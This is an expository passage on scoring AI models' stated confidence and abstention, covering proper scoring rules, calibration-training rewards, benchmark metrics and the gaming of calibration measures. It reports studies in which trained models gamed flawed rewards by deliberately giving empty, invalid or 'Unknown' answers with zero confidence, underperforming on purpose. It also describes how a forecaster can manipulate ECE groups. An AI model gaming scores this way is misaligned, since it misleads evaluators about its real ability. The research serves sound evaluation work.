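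| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus a point if right | Logarithmic score plus a point if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the last rule, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right does better by giving a known wrong answer with zero confidence. A larger bonus would shrink this range but not remove it. As the confidence q approaches zero, ln q falls without limit, so at a low enough confidence the penalty for a right answer exceeds any fixed bonus.

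Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove a general version that lets the bonus vary with the stated confidence. In essence, the rule must be proper, and a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. The second condition then holds at every higher confidence too, because under a proper rule the gap between the two rewards never shrinks as confidence rises. This suggests that the logarithmic score could be repaired by giving it less weight and excluding confidences very close to 0 or 1.

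### Training on answers and confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the repaired Brier score to train language models. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence. Its reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence in either case.

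Their theorem shows that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. It also shows that, among answers with honest confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. They also prove that the repair works for other proper scoring rules if the bonus is at least as large as the maximum amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, that maximum is 1, reached at zero confidence, so the bonus must be at least one point.

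The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

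| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier only, applied after the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

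The combined Brier reward barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidences far more reliable, though on unfamiliar question sets they were still off by 21 percentage points on average. A separate program trained to predict whether the answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other sets. The theorem describes the best possible response to the reward, not how close training will get to it.

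The model trained only on the Brier score started out as accurate as the correctness-trained model, but its accuracy fell to zero. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect. Applying the reward only to the text after the answer prevented this, because the reward then did not train the answer itself.

Damani and colleagues saw no sign that the logarithmic reward made the model fail HotpotQA questions on purpose, although the theory allows for this. They did see it in a simpler task, where the model had to guess the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities and could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, the model gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier reward, it guessed properly and was right 34.4% of the time.

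Tan and colleagues then found the same behaviour on ordinary question sets. They used a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and included a reward that counts the Brier penalty twice. Its best expected score is p(2p − 1), so below 50% a deliberately wrong answer is better. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, the accuracies were:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
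| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was no longer attempting questions it would probably get wrong. Some responses were simply "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. This is good evidence that training can act on a flawed incentive. The confidence labels were honest, since "Unknown" was wrong, so a measure of calibration alone would not reveal that the model had stopped attempting to answer.

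It is hard to predict how much a flawed reward will reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, the doubled penalty made little difference, even on hard problems that the correctness-trained model got right only 32% of the time. A reward that met all of Tan and colleagues' conditions still reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

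### How students and models use the levels

The early UCL data came from 107 anonymous sessions in which students practised true-or-false physiology questions before exams. Students were right on 56% of their level 1 answers, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls within the range for which that level is the best choice. Only four sessions showed clear overconfidence at level 3. However, the students had chosen to practise this way, and nothing depended on their marks.

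UCL later used the scheme in real exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 of them, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 true-or-false questions. To test reliability, Gardner-Medwin correlated students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was 0.859 with certainty-based marks and 0.814 with a plain count of right answers. In the bottom third of each class, where the pass-or-fail decisions fall, it was 0.560 with certainty-based marks and 0.428 with the plain count. Certainty-based marks on one half of the questions also predicted the plain count on the other half slightly better than the plain count on the first half did. If students had chosen their confidence levels carelessly or at random, the levels should have added noise.

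*Check The Scoreboard* scored language models with the same marks, but its prompt didn't mention the switch points. It ranked 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). On ARC, the ranking by confidence marks correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by plain accuracy. Rephrasing the ordinary prompt gave a correlation of 0.93, so the confidence levels changed the order of the models no more than rewording did.

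This is less surprising given that most models chose high confidence on most ARC questions. A model that always chooses level 3 averages 9a − 6, where a is its accuracy, so if every model did that, the two rankings would be identical.

On SuperGPQA, the hardest set, many models moved to levels 1 and 2, and the choice of level mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Command R both got about 18% of the questions right, ranking 30th and 29th on accuracy. Under confidence marking, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed 30th while Command R rose to 20th, probably because Command R chose high confidence less often. A model that is right 18% of the time averages 0.18 marks if it always chooses level 1, and −4.38 if it always chooses level 3.

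The move to lower levels suggests that the models could partly tell hard questions from easy ones, but it is not evidence for or against manipulation. Under a proper rule, a model that maximises its marks and a model that just reports its confidence choose the same levels. A model that ignored the marks and labelled hard questions "low" out of habit would have shown the same shift, because the experiment changed the questions but not the marks. A better test would keep the questions the same and cut the top penalty from −6 to −3. If answers with about a 62% chance of being right then moved from level 1 to level 3, the model would be responding to the marks.

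Some stated confidences contain almost no information. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT marked student work and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model gave nearly the same rating every time, averaging 60 for Claude, 88 for Gemini and 77 for GPT, and higher ratings did not go with smaller errors. The researchers had asked for the ratings only for completeness, so it is unclear whether a reward for accuracy would have improved them.

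### Pass marks, prizes and attitudes to risk

*Using certainty-based marking*, a guide to the version of the scheme built into the teaching software Moodle, tells students that they can't expect to gain by misrepresenting their certainty. This is true if they want the highest average mark and each answer is either right or wrong, but it may not be true if either condition fails.

Partial credit removes the incentive to report confidence honestly. Moodle multiplies the confidence level by the fraction of credit earned, so a half-right answer gets 0.5 marks at level 1 and 1.5 at level 3. The penalty applies only to answers that earn no credit. Someone certain to earn exactly half the credit therefore scores best by claiming the highest confidence. The same problem would arise if an evaluator combined these levels with a rubric that gives credit for each criterion.

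A pass mark gives students a reason to maximise their chance of passing rather than their average mark, which can lead them to misreport their confidence. Suppose a student faces ten questions and has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The honest choice is level 1, which earns 6 marks on average. But if the pass mark is 10, the student passes at level 1 only by getting all ten right, which happens 0.6% of the time. Choosing level 2 throughout lowers the average to 4 marks but raises the chance of passing to 17%, because eight right answers now earn 12 marks. A student who has already reached the pass mark has a reason to understate their confidence instead. With one question left and 90% confidence in the answer, they can choose level 1 without risking the pass, whereas a wrong answer at level 3 would lose six marks and could make them fail.

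Prizes for rank also encourage students to overstate their confidence. If ten students with these chances take the test and nine honestly choose level 1, the tenth can raise their chance of coming first from 10% to about 25% by choosing level 2 throughout (with ties broken at random). A developer who wants to top a leaderboard has the same reason to prefer a model that overstates its confidence.

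Karlsson and Lunander awarded prizes by rank in an experiment with 126 statistics students in Sweden. On each of 20 questions, a right answer scored the student's stated confidence, from 0.25 to 1, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that rose from 0.24 at 50% confidence to 5 at 100%. The best fifth of the students received five bonus points towards their final exam, the next fifth four, and so on down to one for the bottom fifth. The scoring rule for each question was proper, but a student who expected to finish in the bottom fifth could claim certainty without risking a smaller bonus.

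Typical students were overconfident when they stated high confidence and underconfident when they stated low confidence. One student finished with −41 marks and still received a bonus point. The scores alone don't show whether that student was gambling or badly mistaken. Karlsson and Lunander suggest that a pass mark could lead weak students to overstate their confidence, but their experiment had no pass mark.

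Even without a prize or a pass mark, some people dislike losing marks more than they like gaining them. If a student feels each lost mark twice as strongly, level 2 is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) and level 3 is worth 3p − 12(1 − p). The student will then switch from level 1 to level 2 at 80% instead of 67%, and from level 2 to level 3 at 89% instead of 80%, and so will look underconfident despite knowing exactly how likely each answer is to be right.

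The UCL exams fit this pattern, although modesty would produce it too. Gardner-Medwin raised the scores of students whose confidence levels didn't match their results, based on what they would have earned with the best level for each group of answers. Correcting for underconfidence added more than 2% on 18% of papers, while correcting for overconfidence did so on only 3.1%. The adjustment protects cautious students, but it also weakens the incentive to use the levels as intended, because if an examiner applied it in full, a student who wrote 1 for every sure answer and 3 for every doubtful one would lose no marks.

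## What happens when declining to answer removes a question from the score?

Certainty-based marking gives every question a mark, whichever certainty level the student picks. Some tests of language models instead drop a question from the score if the model replies "I don't know". Evaluators then report accuracy when attempted, which is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, and coverage, which is the share of all questions that it attempts.

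Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 50, and it can distinguish the two groups. If it answers everything, it will get 65 right on average, an accuracy of 65%. If it answers only the 50 easier ones, it will get 45 of them right on average, an accuracy of 90%. The score rises with no change in the model's ability, because it leaves out 50 questions on which the model would have gotten about 20 right and 30 wrong. In effect, the model has chosen its own test, as students do when an exam lets them pick which questions to answer.

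Let A be the number of attempted questions and C the expected number of right answers. If a model declines a question that it would get right with probability p, its accuracy when attempted changes from C/A to (C − p)/(A − 1), which is higher whenever p is below C/A. The attempted question it is least likely to get right is always below this average, unless all of them are equally likely to be right. A model can therefore keep raising its score by declining more questions, until it answers only the ones it is most likely to get right.

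In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that released an answer from the open model Qwen3-14B only if the estimated chance that the answer was right exceeded 85%. On 2,000 TriviaQA trivia questions, it released two answers, both right, so its accuracy when attempted was 100%. A better selector released about 21% of the answers, and 89% of those were right. Ranking the two by accuracy when attempted would favor the filter that almost never answers.

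Overall accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, has the opposite fault. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the company's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

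### The F-score and its moving bar

SimpleQA's F-score combines the two kinds of accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy, C/N, and accuracy when attempted, C/A, where N is the number of questions. This simplifies to

F = 2C/(N + A).

One more guess adds 1 to A and, on average, p to C. The expected F-score rises if

2(C + p)/(N + A + 1) > 2C/(N + A).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(N + A) > C, or p > C/(N + A) = F/2. So a guess helps exactly when its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score.

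In the example, answering only the first 50 questions gives F = 90/150 = 0.60, so a further guess raises the score if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. The model has a 40% chance on each of the other questions, and answering them all raises F to 130/200 = 0.65. A model that wants the best F-score should therefore give 50 answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

The better a model does on its other answers, the more confident it must be before guessing raises its F-score. Suppose the second half of the test is harder, and each guess there has a 25% chance of being right. The model that gets 90% of the first half right should now decline the second half, because guessing would lower its F-score from 0.60 to 0.575. A weaker model that gets 40% of the first half right should guess, because guessing would raise its F-score from 0.27 to 0.325.

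F can't exceed 1, so the bar can't exceed 50%, and an evaluator who wants a model to answer only when it is 90% sure can't use an F-score to get that. Models with the same F-score can also make very different numbers of errors. A model that answers all 100 questions, with 60 right and 40 wrong, has an F-score of 0.60, and so does one that answers only 50, with 45 right and 5 wrong.

### Letting the evaluator fix the bar

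Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose an explicit confidence target. The evaluator chooses a threshold t and states it in the prompt, along with the marks: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected mark for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better exactly when p is greater than t. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The correct value is 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the bar at 67%.)

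The total is a sum of separate marks, so how the model does on one question doesn't affect whether it should answer another. For the model in the example, the expected totals are:

| Target t | Penalty | All 100 answered | Only the 90% questions answered | None answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −40 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −250 | 0 | 0 |

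Declining questions the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly raises its score only when the target is above 40%, which is when the evaluator wants it to decline them. The model still chooses which questions to attempt, but it can't raise its score by choosing differently from what the evaluator asked for.

Explicit targets are closely related to the Brier score. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) multiply every mark by 1 − t, so that an attempted question earns y − t, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model states a confidence c and a program releases its answer for every target below c. The average mark over all targets from 0 to 1 is then cy − c²/2. Twice that is y − (y − c)², or one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence. Damani and colleagues used this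 reward in training, and an explicit target tests it at one threshold at a time.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the prompt has to state the target. If it doesn't, a cautious model will do better under one hidden penalty and a bold model under another, and only a model that is always right can be best under all of them. With a stated target, one model could in principle be best at every threshold. Their 2026 article concedes that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test without a stated target is closer to ordinary use.

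### Which benchmarks use which score

Most well-known benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues checked in 2025, nine gave nothing for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions from many fields) and SWE-bench (software repairs). The exception, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" can earn some credit, though perhaps less than a fair answer containing falsehoods. In 2026, they again found that the vast majority of popular evaluations marked answers simply as right or wrong.

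Benchmarks for factual accuracy vary more. SimpleQA has an F-score, but according to Kalai and colleagues, people often report its plain accuracy as the headline figure, which its creators did not intend. Another recent measure, the "net score", subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a fixed confidence target of 50%.

| Score | A guess helps when | Where evaluators use it |
|---|---|---|
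| Overall accuracy | p is above 0 | nine of the ten benchmarks checked in 2025; often SimpleQA |
| Accuracy when attempted | p is above the current score | studies of abstention, usually alongside coverage |
| F-score | p is above F/2 | SimpleQA |
| Net score | p is above 0.5 | some recent hallucination tests |
| Explicit target | p is above t | experiments on existing question sets |

### Stating the rule in the prompt

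An explicit target rewards honest abstention, but many models in the earlier experiments didn't apply it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) investigated why, using six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of its rules gave 0 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering could only lose points. The models still refused only 6 to 42% of the time on GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93 to 99% of the time. The models could evidently identify a bad bet, but mostly didn't do so while also trying to answer a science question.

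With a penalty of 8 points per error, asking for an answer, a confidence level and a decision on whether to answer or refuse in three successive prompts raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made almost no difference. Even with separate prompts, the models would have scored higher by refusing every question. When the payoffs favoured guessing, separate prompts lowered the scores slightly because the models refused too often.

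In January 2026, Wang and colleagues ran RiskEval, which tested ten newer models on HLE, GPQA and school mathematics. In one version, the prompt explicitly told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this barely changed how often they abstained.

Larger models respond somewhat better to a stated penalty, at least when it is low. When Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of 1 point per error, all four frontier models got higher net scores than on the same test without the statement. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46.

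Telling a model it may abstain can also make it withhold too many answers. To measure this, *I-CALM* (April 2026) used a two-stage test. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been right. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure people and things. The full prompt included a request for the model's confidence, the payoffs described earlier (+1, −1 and +0.4), and a list of principles such as telling the truth.

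| Prompt | Coverage | Accuracy when attempted | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 78% | 88% | 53% |
| Full prompt | 56% | 65% | 64% | 19% |

The simple instruction scores better on accuracy when attempted, even though it made the model decline more than half of the questions it could have answered correctly. The same instruction led Meta's Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of the questions. Removing the payoffs from the full prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and made its abstentions less concentrated on questions it would have got wrong.

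The exact wording can matter more than the target. Moon (November 2026) gave 12 versions of small open models a 75% target, worded in several ways. The models abstained on 24% of questions when the rule was stated as points lost for errors, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of that rule. With a line that allowed "I don't know" but set no target, they abstained on 55%. Under the original wording of the rule, all 12 scored below the zero they would have earned by always abstaining.

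### Training a model to follow the target

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any stated target had failed, which He and colleagues attribute to how the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), normalizes rewards. GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong. At a target of 10%, the rewards are 1 and −0.11, which are 0.56 above and below the average. At 90%, they are 1 and −9, which are 5 above and below it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the difference in penalty disappears. It also disappears in any other group with only two distinct rewards, and most groups had one or two.

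He and colleagues removed the division. That preserved the penalties but let those at high targets dominate training, so they gradually scaled the rewards down by a factor that reached 1 − t at the end. The scaling doesn't change the threshold for answering, because it multiplies every reward at a given target by the same positive number.

They trained the open model Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with randomly chosen targets, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With the same training, the earlier method's abstention rate barely changed with the target. When the target was 0, meaning the model should always answer, it was right 57.4% of the time, slightly below the 58.2% for a model trained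 only to answer correctly.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to adjust its abstentions to a stated rule. The model still fell well short of its target, reaching 81% instead of 90%. A larger version, with 30 billion parameters, almost always met its targets on mathematics. But on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, it missed them by an average of 37 percentage points and scored below a model that always abstains.

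Terven and colleagues saw less benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B with rewards of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the stated target. Training cut the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the method. But linking the penalty to the target had no clear advantage over a fixed penalty. The difference in score was 0.036, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084.

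The reward that Terven and colleagues used may partly explain their result. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the shift. The model can learn about the target only from questions where some sampled responses are answers and others are abstentions. When He and colleagues used the same reward throughout training, their model also failed to distinguish between targets. However, Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, so the amount of training could also explain their result.

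Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples of when to answer at targets of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at an easier 30% target that it hadn't seen in training. Training on more targets corrected this, so that the model answered more questions at easier targets, but the behaviour remained fragile. At a 75% target, adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 5% to 93%.

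### Applying the threshold outside the model

To avoid relying on the model to decide when to decline, an evaluator can have it answer every question, then use a program to estimate the chance that each answer is right and discard those below the target t. Raising t then can't increase coverage. The model can still influence which questions count, but only through its answers and whatever the program uses to estimate confidence.

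When Wang and colleagues applied the correct cutoff to the models' stated confidences on HLE, the average score at high penalties rose for all ten models but stayed below zero, because the confidences themselves were inaccurate. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence, for example, averaged 94%, with a calibration error of 82 percentage points.

Recalibration can correct some of this. An evaluator takes questions with known answers, checks how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and replaces the raw confidence with that frequency. Moon did this with the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. At targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, the program released 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those were right. These results roughly met the targets, but they depended on calibrating with the test questions' own labels. When Moon calibrated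 on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the program released too many answers at the 75% target and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model as a selector to judge whether an answer was right. They compared it, on the same answers, with a recalibrated filter based on the original model's own judgement. Averaged over targets of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The lower error rate can't come from answering fewer questions, because coverage went up. On NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter on average but scored slightly below always abstaining.

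External thresholds and training on explicit targets have similar results where researchers have compared them directly. He et al. compared their method, which trains a model on explicit targets, with an external threshold, where a program checks the model's stated confidence against the target. The model used with the external threshold was trained with Damani et al.'s reward. The external threshold scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), and training on the target scored higher with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). Prompting alone is less reliable than either method. An external threshold seems the safer choice for an evaluator who has only a finished model and some labelled questions, provided those questions resemble the ones in the test.

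### Scores can mislead even when nobody games them

A model that ignores the stated penalty hasn't changed its output to obtain a better standard, so it isn't manipulating anything. If it answers every question regardless of the target t, its average mark is (a − t)/(1 − t), where a is its accuracy. Changing t only puts the same accuracy on a different scale.

Models are difficult to compare when they differ in how readily they answer. Suppose two models have the knowledge described in the 100-question example, but one answers everything and the other always declines the 40% questions. The first scores 10 points higher than the second at a target of 25% and 70 points lower at a target of 75%. An evaluator who used only one target could mistake this difference in habit for a difference in knowledge, or for a response to the rule.

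Something similar appears in the results that Kalai and colleagues report for SimpleQA, where they used each model's default settings:

| Model | Right when told never to abstain | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

(GPT-5's 0.05, for example, is 49% right answers minus 44% wrong ones.)

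Stating the rule reversed the order of the last three models, although they did about equally well when they had to answer every question. The scores imply that, without a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions, GPT-5 about 7% and Grok 4 about 4%. Declining more often gave Claude the best net score of the three in that condition, but also the lowest plain accuracy, 37%. Testing each model both with abstention forbidden and at several targets helps separate its knowledge from how readily it answers.

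Evaluators also have to decide what counts as abstaining, because a reply can express doubt and still name an answer. For one reasoning model, Moon found that a language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for a clear statement in the first sentence counted 1%.

Grading errors matter more as the target rises. At a target of 90%, marking one right answer as wrong turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 9, which cancels the credit for ten right answers. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, and the review found that 40 responses the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Such errors are usually a risk when a grader accepts only listed wordings. The sample deliberately included different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give the overall error rate.

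## Can a forecaster game the groups that its own forecasts create?

An evaluator can also check stated confidences directly, by comparing them with how often the answers were right. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. The usual measure of how far they fall short is the expected calibration error (ECE), which takes three steps:

1. Group the forecasts by stated value.
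2. In each group, find the gap between the stated value and the share of times the event happened.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives 40 days a 20% chance of rain and another 60 days a 70% chance. It rains on 10 of the 40 days (25%) and 36 of the 60 (60%). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08. When forecasts take many values, evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 60 to 70%, and compare each bin's average forecast with how often it rained.

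The forecaster chooses which group a day joins by choosing that day's forecast. In the example, the 70% group had six rainy days too few. Suppose the forecaster now knows that it will rain on each of the next 20 days. If it forecasts 100% each time, the 70% group will still be six rainy days short, and the ECE over all 120 days will be 0.067. Forecasting 70% each time brings the group to 56 rainy days out of 80, which is exactly 70%, and lowers the ECE to 0.017. As in the sure/unsure example, moving strong cases into a weak group corrects the group's average.

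### Balancing a coin

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this trick produces a perfect score. Outcomes come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin flip that gives 1 or 0, the second is always 0, and the third is always 1. The forecaster knows the pattern and sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

| Coin | Outcomes | Honest forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
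|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

The honest forecaster is always right about the certain outcomes, but coins rarely split evenly. In 300 rounds there are 100 flips, and the number of 1s misses 50 by about 4 on average. In 30,000 rounds it misses 5,000 by about 40. Haghtalab and colleagues add up the errors instead of averaging them, so the honest penalty grows with the square root of the number of rounds. (The average error per forecast shrinks, from 0.013 to 0.0013.)

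After forecasting 1/2 for the coin, the strategic forecaster also forecasts 1/2 for an outcome it already knows, choosing the one opposite to the coin's result. Every block then has two forecasts of 1/2, one where the outcome is 1 and one where it is 0, so the penalty is zero however the coins fall. The strategy would show up in the Brier score, because giving even odds on 100 known outcomes doubles the total squared error over 300 rounds from 25 to 50.

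A forecaster can game its groups with far fewer false forecasts. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a version of the example in which all the coin flips come first, then all the certain 0s, then all the certain 1s. If 54 of 100 flips come up 1, the forecaster can say 1/2 on eight of the certain 0s and be honest about everything else. The group of 1/2 forecasts then has 108 outcomes, of which 54, exactly half, are 1s.

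### Complete, sound and truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues set out three properties that a calibration measure should have. The penalty ranges from 0 to T, the number of rounds.

- A measure is **complete** if accurate forecasts get a small penalty. Someone who forecasts every outcome perfectly should get zero, and someone who states the true bias of a coin on every flip should get a penalty that grows more slowly than T.
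- It is **sound** if forecasts that are systematically wrong get a penalty proportional to T. Examples are always predicting the opposite of what happens, or always stating the wrong bias for a coin.
- It is **truthful** if a forecaster who knows the true chance of the next outcome minimises the expected penalty by stating it. Approximate truthfulness allows the honest penalty to exceed the lowest possible one by a fixed factor.

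ECE is complete and sound but far from truthful. Suppose the coins in the blocks all have slightly different biases, between 1/4 and 3/4. The honest forecaster states each bias only once, so each of these forecasts forms its own group. Since a single flip gives 0 or 1, each of those groups is off by at least 1/4. Over 300 rounds the honest penalty is at least 25, and it grows in proportion to T. The strategic forecaster says 1/2 for every coin, balances it as before, and still gets a penalty of zero. Haghtalab and colleagues call this difference a truthfulness gap and found the same gap in maximum swap regret, which measures how much someone acting on the forecasts could have gained by responding differently to each stated value.

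Measures that treat neighbouring forecasts as almost the same group do better, because small differences in bias no longer matter. Four of them (smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval calibration error and Laplace-kernel calibration error) still have a gap between zero and the square root of T, as the original coin example shows. For U-calibration, which compares the forecasts with the best single fixed forecast under every proper scoring rule, the gap is between a constant and the square root of T.

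A forecaster can exploit these measures even when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a fair coin is flipped 10,000 times, and the first 5,000 flips give 2,535 ones, 35 more than a forecast of 1/2 implies. A forecaster who then predicts slightly more than 0.507 will tend to overpredict by enough to cancel the surplus, and can repeat the strategy once the surplus is gone. The errors offset each other because smooth calibration error treats 0.507 and 0.5 as nearly the same forecast. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that strategies like this work for any independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Honest forecasts produce an error that grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, T, while the strategic error grows only with a power of log T.

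Proper scoring rules are exactly truthful, but they aren't complete, because even the best possible forecasts can accumulate a large penalty. A forecaster who says 1/2 for every fair coin flip can't do better, yet the squared error is 0.25 on each flip, so the total grows in proportion to the number of flips. The score combines miscalibration with the unpredictability of the events. If a forecaster says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time, the average squared error (the Brier score) is 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from chance and only 0.01 from miscalibration. This forecaster scores better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster of coins, so an evaluator can't tell from Brier scores alone who is better calibrated.

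### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Their method works on any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts. Over T forecasts, the expected total calibration error grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

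The forecaster has to randomise. An opponent who could predict the next forecast would make the outcome 1 whenever the forecast was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the forecast in every group would be off by at least 1/2.

One way to randomise is to keep a running tally, for each forecast value, of how many more or fewer 1s have occurred than expected. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and so far the 40% group has 6 more 1s than expected and the 50% group has 3 fewer. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. A 1 would increase the imbalance if it fell in the 40% group and reduce it if it fell in the 50% group, and a 0 would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whichever outcome the opponent picks, so large imbalances build up only slowly. If no tally is close to balanced, there is always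 a neighbouring pair with too many 1s in the lower group and too few in the higher one, because the 0% group can never have too few 1s and the 100% group can never have too many.

A long record of good calibration is therefore not evidence of expertise. Someone who has never looked at a weather map could use this method and pass the same test as a meteorologist. But only the meteorologist can say in advance which days will be wet, and a test of expertise has to reward that ability. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% and a perfect forecast are both calibrated, but their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.

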